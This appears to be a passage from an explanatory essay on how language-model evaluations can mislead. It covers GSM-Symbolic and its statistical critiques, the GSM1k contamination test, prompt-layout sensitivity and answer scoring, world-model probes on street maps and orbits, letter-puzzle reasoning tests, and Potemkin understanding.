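Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking how much scores varied between exams, but Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than chance alone would predict. Its best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, yet its 50 scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points. At its average accuracy of 79%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4. The variation was probably smaller because every exam used the same 100 templates, so the easy questions stayed easy.

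In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that most of the drops are not significant on these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that anyone who understands a question should solve every renamed version of it, so testers should look at single questions rather than totals. Gemma2-9B solved some questions in their original form but failed renamed versions of them. They have a point, because gains and losses on single questions can cancel out in an average.

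*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts such cases using 677 pairs of problems that differ only in the names or in how a number is written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". A "flip" is a pair in which the model solves the original and fails the variant. Testers should also count the pairs that change from wrong to right, because flips can occur even when the variants are no harder for the model than the originals. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem, and it solves 90 of 100 originals. On the variants, it will on average fail 9 of those 90 and solve 9 of the 10 it had failed.

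Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own level of difficulty, so differences between easy and hard questions no longer obscure the comparison. Results changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, including Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 20 tests would be significant by chance alone, so the effect is real for some models but far from universal.

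### Larger numbers

Some models may have done worse on the new versions because the sums were harder. In the template about toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, while the original problem had a total of 62 and an answer of 14. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how reliably two models add, then estimated their chances of getting all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's entire 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama-3-8B, the gap was only 0.8 points.

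That estimate covers only one template, but Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers in both sets of problems and found that those in the new set do tend to be larger. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were unimportant. They checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its answers, and 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. But small differences add up over several steps. If a problem takes four equations and any error spoils the answer, 95.7% of answers to the original problems and 93.4% of answers to the new ones would be free of arithmetic errors. Arithmetic would then account for about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

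To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop was no longer statistically significant when the model wrote Python code and a computer did the calculating, which suggests weak arithmetic. The same happened with Gemma-2b when the examples first listed every quantity under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original prompt and did not seem to depend on the size of the numbers. The researchers could attribute these two drops only to patterns learnt in training. These diagnoses are tentative, because a drop can lose its statistical significance without disappearing.

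### A new exam in the style of an old one

A template can only produce questions that closely resemble the original. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead had people write a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. Scale AI paid writers to invent problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the researchers dropped every problem where the two answers differed. They also dropped some problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, a precaution that would have helped GSM-Symbolic. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

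A tester can estimate contamination by subtracting a model's accuracy on the new exam from its accuracy on the old one. If the exams are equally hard, a model that has learned nothing specific to the old one should do equally well on both, so any higher accuracy on the old exam shows how much that score overstates the model's ability to solve new problems.

The comparison therefore depends on the two exams being equally hard, which the researchers checked by testing people. Fourteen people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each exam. They averaged 4.07 on the old exam and 4.36 on the new one, so the new exam was no harder and perhaps slightly easier. In another check, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

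The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new exam. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half the new problems, which it cannot have memorised. Each exam has more than 1,200 questions, so the standard error of the gap is about 2 points at an accuracy near 50%. Phi-2's loss is therefore unlikely to be noise. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap.

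The developers of the models without a gap may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have reasoned well enough not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

The gap is an imperfect measure of contamination. A model usually gives a higher probability to the text of a question that was in its training data. The researchers therefore compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8K questions with the size of its gap, and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they gave the questions a high probability and their public training data contained a few of them. One model trained specifically for maths had a large gap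 but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on very similar material. A developer can also inflate a score without leaking any questions, by training several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark.

Also, GSM1k could serve as a held-out test only for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld the problems to keep them out of training data, but promised to publish them by June 2025 at the latest.

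### The layout of the prompt

Prompts for multiple-choice and classification tasks usually label their parts with words such as "Passage" and "Answer". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the capitals, spaces, punctuation and numbering around such labels. They tested 53 tasks, mostly on LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and tried ten random layouts for each task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, but with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 when the researchers searched 320 layouts.

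A spread can only grow as testers try more layouts, so these figures describe the extremes, not what a typical user would see. Layouts also affect models differently, which is a more serious problem. When one layout was better than another for LLaMA-2-7B, it was also better for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, switching to a different layout put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. A ranking based on a single layout may therefore depend partly on details such as punctuation. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over several layouts.

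Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reply that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Automatic scorers often accept only answers in a fixed form, so a correct answer in other words gets no credit. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers in the conventional way, and then by asking another language model whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

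On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Using a model as the judge also raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

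The conventional method for these questions was to compare the probabilities of the answer options. Measuring probability was fairer in most of the grammar tests, but it can mislead here. A model about to write "The correct answer is B" may give very little probability to "A" or "B" as the next token, so the comparison is between two tiny probabilities that have little to do with the model's choice.

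On MATH, a collection of competition maths problems, the conventional scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. So a fixed rule can work well if it accepts every correct form of an answer.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by recording unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong. The numbers below are invented.

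| Result on 100 questions | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 56 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 |
| No recognisable answer | 5 | 34 |

Measured accuracy falls by 24 points, but among the answers the scorer could parse, 84% were right in layout A and 85% in layout B. Someone should read the 34 answers it could not parse. If most of them give the right answer in different words, the scorer is at fault. If the model rambled or repeated the question, the failure is real, and a user would not have got an answer.

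Sclar and colleagues took the first of these steps by recording how often a model's output matched any of the permitted answers, right or wrong. The correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models. Much of the difference in accuracy between layouts therefore came from outputs that matched none of the permitted answers, at least when the scorer looked for an exact match at the start of the output.

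Another useful check is to score the same task by two rules. In one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, the model has to sort passages by the kind of stereotype they contain. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options, but lowered it from 61% to 33% when the scorer looked for an exact match. When the better layout depends on the scoring rule, accuracy with either layout is weak evidence of whether the model can do the task.

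For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had annotators check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, and the annotators' verdicts closely matched the judge's. This supports the claim that scoring explains most of the variation in the models they tested. It does not show how much of the earlier spread came from scoring, because that spread was measured on older models and with different changes.

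### Irrelevant sentences and newer models

The irrelevant-sentence result had held up against the statistical objections, so researchers later questioned the sentences themselves. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test of GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant sentences, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Adding them lowered accuracy about as much as in 2024.

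However, many of the new sentences were arguably relevant. In a basketball problem, the new sentence stated that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", and a careful reader might well deduct the points. GPT-5.5 then classified every new sentence and labelled only 117 as truly irrelevant, such as one stating that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. On the problems containing those 117 sentences, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

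With 117 questions and an accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a small drop but not one of 30 points. The same 2024 version of GPT-4o that had dropped from 94.9% to 63.1% in Apple's test also stopped failing. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the choice of sentences, not progress in the models.

Some of Apple's own sentences have the same fault. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, which ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini compared the cost of what was left and answered $39. That is a sensible reading, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention the donation. A wrong answer to the kiwi problem is harder to defend this way, because small kiwis still count towards the total.

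A weakness of the new test is that it relied on a language model, GPT-5.5, to pick out the irrelevant sentences. GPT-5.5 may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. A second model given the same task agreed with it only modestly and kept 36% of the sentences, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. Accuracy did not fall measurably with either selection.

Giving people the problems could settle the matter, but neither Apple's researchers nor the new test's creators did so. Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that new names would not confuse a pupil who understands the maths. Ullman made a similar assumption about the false-belief stories, but people turned out to fail half of the changes. The timed trial of GSM1k provides a human baseline for old and new problems, but not for reworded problems or ones with an irrelevant sentence.

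Arithmetic no longer seems to be an obstacle at this level. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of solving GSM-Symbolic problems and found that having the model write a program was the least robust. The model already did the sums reliably in plain text, so the program brought little benefit. If the model misread the problem, running the program accurately would still give a wrong answer.

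Even in models from 2025, individual answers vary more with wording than average accuracy does. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini answered 50 of the MATH problems under all 12 templates. Its answers were all right or all wrong on 68% of the problems. On the other 32%, its success depended on the template, although its average accuracy hardly changed. For Gemma-2, success depended on the template for 48% of a set of very hard science questions. This variation is tolerable when comparing models, but someone who asks a question once cannot tell whether another wording would have produced a different answer.

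*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026) looks for this problem in answers that seem completely reliable. It takes problems that a model solves every time and rewrites them in seven ways, including new names, paraphrases, typing errors and distracting sentences. One of the seven tests more than rewording, because it adds a contradiction and the model should report that no solution exists. The paper calls the original answer "spurious" if accuracy falls by at least 25 points on any kind of rewrite, and "robust" if it never falls by more than 10 points. The models tested include gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort.

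Such a label depends on the worst of seven results, so it needs many rewrites of each kind. If a tester used only four of each, a single failure would be a 25-point drop. A model that solves 98% of all rewrites would still fail at least one of the 28 about 43% of the time, and each time its answer would count as spurious.

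## Tests on street maps and planetary orbits that differ from the training data

Developers usually keep some data out of training and use it as a held-out test. If the test cases are a random sample, a high score predicts success on other cases of the same kind but not on different kinds, just as a poll of randomly chosen French voters predicts a French election but not a German one. Even a newly written exam such as GSM1k has this limit, because its writers imitated the older GSM8k as closely as they could.

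Testers can often infer more from a person's success than from a language model's. A taxi driver who always finds the shortest way across Manhattan probably knows the streets and will find another way if one is closed. A language model that does as well may have learned the streets or only the usual routes. To find out which, testers need a deliberate distribution shift, with cases that differ in kind from the training data but follow from the same underlying structure.

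### Streets as a set of states

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran such a test on routes through Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on text that gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. They trained one model on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

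The researchers knew the right answers because they had a finite-state description of the streets, which lists the states, the legal moves from each, and the state each move leads to. For example, a town might have four junctions, with A and B in the north, C directly south of A, and D directly south of B. Two-way streets join A to C, C to D, and D to B, but no street joins A to B.

| Junction | Legal moves |
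|---|---|
| A | South to C |
| B | South to D |
| C | North to A, east to D |
| D | North to B, west to C |

Sequences that end in the same place must allow the same continuations. From C, the rides "east" and "north, south, east" both end at D, so the driver can go north or west after either. A model that allows "west" after only one of these rides is treating one junction as two.

A model must distinguish between sequences that end in different places. From C, "north" ends at A and "east, north" ends at B. The only legal move from either junction is south, so testing the next move alone cannot show whether the model distinguishes A from B. Testing two moves can, because "south, east" is legal from A but not from B. A model that allows "south, east" after both sequences fails to distinguish the two junctions.

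The real map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. A state includes the destination as well as the current junction. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1%.

### Good routes and bad detours

The models produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. For the model trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible. The table compares two common tests with the two new probes. The second column shows how well a simple classifier predicts the current junction from the model's hidden states. A perfect score on each test is 1.00.

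| Training routes | Next move is legal | Junction readable from hidden states | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The three models get almost the same results on the common tests but very different results on the new probes. A legal next move proves little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

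The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

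The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly 30% of such rides would include at least one. In the test, 31% of rides failed, which suggests that the model could hardly ever recover from a single detour. The model trained on random walks did much better, but detours also differed less from its training data, because random walks are full of pointless turns. When the researchers instead forced this model to take its lowest-probability legal move at each detour, it succeeded on 51% of rides with a 75% chance of a detour at each move.

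Finally, the researchers drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Their program added a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The map from the random-walks model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random slips. They concluded that the models had not come close to recovering the street map.

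### A faithful map and a lost driver

A model may make an illegal turn because its internal map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on a correct map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walks model to find out which. They identified a pattern of activity for each junction and tested whether the model used it. When they changed the model's internal position to a junction next to the destination, its next move led to the destination in at least one trial for 99.3% of the junctions they could test.

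They also tested the streets by inserting the pattern for a junction, giving the model a legal move and checking which junction's pattern grew most. The correct junction's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The model's map is therefore largely accurate.

The model makes illegal moves mostly because it loses track of which junction it is at. Its internal patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, so when the pattern for the current junction weakens, the pattern for another can take over. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other junction but not at the current one. This risk was highest late in a ride that was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map test. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

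The same-place probe has a related weakness, the auxiliary demand of keeping track of a long continuation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of rides that ended at the same junction. The model failed the probe on 94 of them, yet its hidden states identified the right junction after both rides in every pair. The errors arose later, during the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination farther away and left the first part of each ride unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

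This refutes the inference from bad routes to a bad map, but only for the random-walks model, which had already done best on the probes. It does not vindicate the shortest-paths model, which usually failed after a single detour. Vafa and colleagues also obtained similar maps when they chose starts and destinations as in the training data, which unusually long rides cannot easily explain. For a passenger, a model that loses track of its location is no better than one with a bad map.

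The weakness may come from the training method. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so training it to predict the next one does not push it to keep a compact summary of the current state. They trained models to predict both the next token and their own next hidden state, and report more compact representations and better results on tests of how well models represent their surroundings.

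### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

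The data were 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets and recorded either every week or every six months. The trained model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the squared error from guessing that the planet had not moved.

The researchers then tested the model's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to extrapolate from a few examples. Someone who knows Newton's law and sees the force on a planet at a few points can work out the force at the others. The researchers trained the model further on the forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

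They repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

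As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It estimated each force from the two most similar known cases, and the program recovered Newton's law from these estimates in all five samples. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transformer was given only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path in these simulations, so the transformer could not infer the mass from the path. The researchers partly made up for this by giving it two force values from each test system. In a more convincing experiment, they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does depend on both masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

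They also tested the large language models o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not say what they were. Most predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were simpler than those for the small model but still did not match Newton's law.

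These models had been trained on a great deal of physics, so the result shows at most that they did not recognise where the law applied. Calculating hundreds of values was also an auxiliary demand of the test. In the published example, the planet's distance from the sun differs by only about 5% between the first and last positions, which makes the law harder to spot. The test had no human baseline and no version that called the values forces, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the wording.

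### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the small model's failure partly on how the researchers had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The model started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

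Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could see. With 100 positions, the model resembled Kepler's approach, since its hidden states encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it resembled Newton's approach, since its hidden states encoded the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

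The model with the longer memory also made better predictions. It had learned a real structure, the ellipse, though not the one physicists value most. A tester who looked only for Newton's law would have missed it. But ellipses help little with problems other than orbits, so the original criticism still applies to the hope that accurate predictions will lead a model to general laws.

The improved models also had an easier task, because every orbit had the same central mass and so the force depended only on position. Liu and colleagues read the force from hidden states, whereas the earlier test required a model to extrapolate from a few known forces. They did not show that their models would pass the earlier test.

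### Step-by-step reasoning on unfamiliar letter puzzles

The same question arises for models that write out intermediate steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles with two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. For "APPL", a shift followed by a move gives "NCCY" and then "CCYN". The models receive the letters and a code for each operation, and write the intermediate result before the answer.

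The researchers shifted the test away from the training data in three ways:

- **Task.** They trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth. It answered 0.01% correctly, compared with 100% on familiar pairs.
- **Length.** A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of three or five letters. It tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.
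- **Format.** Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more symbols in the question.

In the task test, the model always got the intermediate result right but almost always got the final answer wrong. For example, a model asked to shift each letter of "APPL" 13 places through the alphabet, twice, would correctly write "NCCY" after the first shift. But in training, an initial shift was always followed by moving the first letter to the end, so the model would answer "CCYN" instead of "APPL". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning copies patterns from the training data.

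The training data, however, fit the rule "carry out both codes" and the rule "move the first letter after every shift" equally well. A person would probably choose the first. With only two operations, the model also had little evidence that operations can combine freely. Adding examples of the missing pair, about 0.015% of the data, quickly fixed the problem. This fits the researchers' view that models need to have seen similar patterns, but it also suggests that the model already knew the operations and needed very few examples to learn to combine them.

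The format test has a different weakness. If a tester replaces a letter with a meaningless symbol, nobody can recover the original letter, so a wrong answer may not be evidence about the model's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which in simplified form is:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error

Loss measures how wrong the answers are, and B is the largest possible loss on one question. Δ is 0 if the test and training questions come from the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so it does not predict that a model will fail after a shift. In the task and length tests, no test question could have appeared in training, so Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, and any score is consistent with it, even a perfect one. The evidence against the models therefore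 comes from the experiments.

### From small models to large ones

Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small for us to learn much from it about reasoning models. It also argues that the puzzles only require following a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models try an approach, detect that it is failing and switch to another. The study also did not test people, who struggle with unfamiliar problems too.

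Zhao and colleagues have evidence against the objection about size. They found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two larger language models that they trained further on two-step puzzles.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
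| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |

Size alone evidently does not solve the problem. But the larger models also learned the puzzles from a narrow set of examples, and the published prompts do not define the codes. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can produce a narrow skill even in a large model, but not what such a model would do if someone explained the operations. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on the scrambled alphabet suggest that a strong reasoning model can often follow an unfamiliar rule when the prompt contains the necessary information.

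Large models have failed some of the same probes as small ones. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about where three people sat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined every seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after one set than after the other, and it scored only 0.21 on the same-place probe. The test did not include reasoning models.

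Later experiments tested whether models can combine skills after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found more transfer when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After training on single features, such as gravity or a rotating box, the model could combine them in one program. It still scored near zero on kinds of motion that required a new approach. The paper suggests that combining program parts is easier than inventing a new step in an argument.

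The training before reinforcement learning may matter too. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains if the models' earlier training had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement if it had included only the separate problems. The paper notes that this result conflicts with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

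Model size does not fully explain which models succeed on these tests. What a model has practised combining also seems to matter, and an experiment would have to vary size and the variety of training separately to measure the effect of each. Researchers can afford to do this with small models, and they can check exactly what was in the training data. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model has already seen a test case, but they can make that less likely by writing new puzzles by hand, as the makers of some grid puzzles do.

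## Defining a concept and applying it

GPT-4o can explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Researchers then gave it a verse whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line was missing its last word. The model filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Unlike the street-map tests, which gave a model the same task in new cases, these tests keep the concept the same and change the task from defining it to using it.

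### Keystone sets

A teacher can usually find out whether a pupil understands what a haiku is by asking a few questions, without checking the pupil's verdict on every possible poem. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

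To make the argument precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function:

f: X → {0, 1}

X is the set of all texts relevant to the concept, such as poems or proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function that assigns 1 to every text in X that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. The one correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people may hold, and F_m is the set that models may hold.

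A keystone set, S, is a set of texts that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right, with no text to spare. In symbols, for every f in F_h:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the lines must have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Suppose also that a model classifies any three-line poem of up to 17 syllables as a haiku.

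| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Model that accepts up to 17 syllables | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. The 5-7-5 poem is not, because people who accept any three lines also accept it. The model passes the test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but it wrongly accepts the 4-6-4 poem. A model has Potemkin understanding when it agrees with f* on the whole keystone set but disagrees with it on some other example.

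### When an exam for people works for models

The main formal result is that keystone sets are a valid test for models if F_m = F_h. This follows from the definition, since a model limited to human misunderstandings cannot pass with any of them. But the test does not need the two sets to be equal. It is enough that no wrong model interpretation agrees with the correct one on the whole keystone set. In symbols, for every f in F_m:

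if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

This is the definition of a keystone set with models in place of people, and it can hold even if models misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. Suppose a model accepts any poem that mentions a season, and the 5-8-5 poem on the test is about autumn. The model accepts the poem and so fails the test, as it should, even though neither group of people makes the same mistake.

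The paper's abstract claims that such exams are valid for models only if the models' misunderstandings mirror those of people. This claim is stronger than the formal result, and the season example shows that it does not follow. To discredit an exam, a critic must therefore show that a model passes it while misunderstanding the concept, not just that the model makes strange mistakes.

A tester who finds such a model can fix the exam by adding a question the model gets wrong, such as the 4-6-4 poem. Teachers know from long experience which mistakes pupils make, but nobody has a comparable list for models.

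### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example was a true instance. The examples included entries from recent poetry competitions, games devised by economics doctoral students and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
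- **Generating.** The model wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a theme and a required word.
- **Editing.** The model completed or changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is based on the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The summary table in the published version prints 0.44 for classifying, but its detailed table gives 0.55, which matches the average of the seven models.)

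The classification error rate is on a different scale from the other two figures. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples, while they failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks.

Halving the other two figures as well would be a mistake. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have generation rates of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so they failed every time. If those rates were doubled, the models would have failed only half the time and the standard error would not be zero. A similar check works for the editing rates. DeepSeek-R1's rate for literary techniques is 0.58, or 7 failures out of 12, and half of that would be 3.5 failures, which is impossible.

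Averaging the seven models' results within each domain, with the classification rates halved, gives these plain error rates:

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Psychological biases were the hardest concepts to classify and the easiest to generate, while game theory was the reverse. This pattern could arise because the tasks differ in what they require besides understanding the concept. A single gap between defining and using concepts would not produce it. One game-theory task requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes with no number repeated. This takes a lot of calculation even for someone who understands the concept. Game theory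 also accounted for 630 of the 791 edited answers, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory.

The right answer is less certain when classifying a Reddit post than when doing a calculation. Three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority vote determined the right answer. A model that disagreed with a two-to-one vote would have agreed with one of the psychologists.

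### What would people have scored?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. To address the concern that the tasks were too hard, they present failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. For example, they asked GPT-4o for the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, and it answered 4, although it had just explained that any two sides must add up to more than the third. Asked to complete "___ man" as the first line of a haiku, it offered "Old", which gives the line two syllables instead of five. These mistakes are odd, but the researchers selected them, so the examples do not show how many of the errors were of this kind.

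The experiment also needs a human baseline because its framework depends on a claim about people. It treats a correct definition as a keystone set, which assumes that everyone who can define a concept can use it. But pupils often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The researchers say that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it, and that one might want to see the student use it a few times. If so, a definition is not a keystone set even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be failing as people often do.

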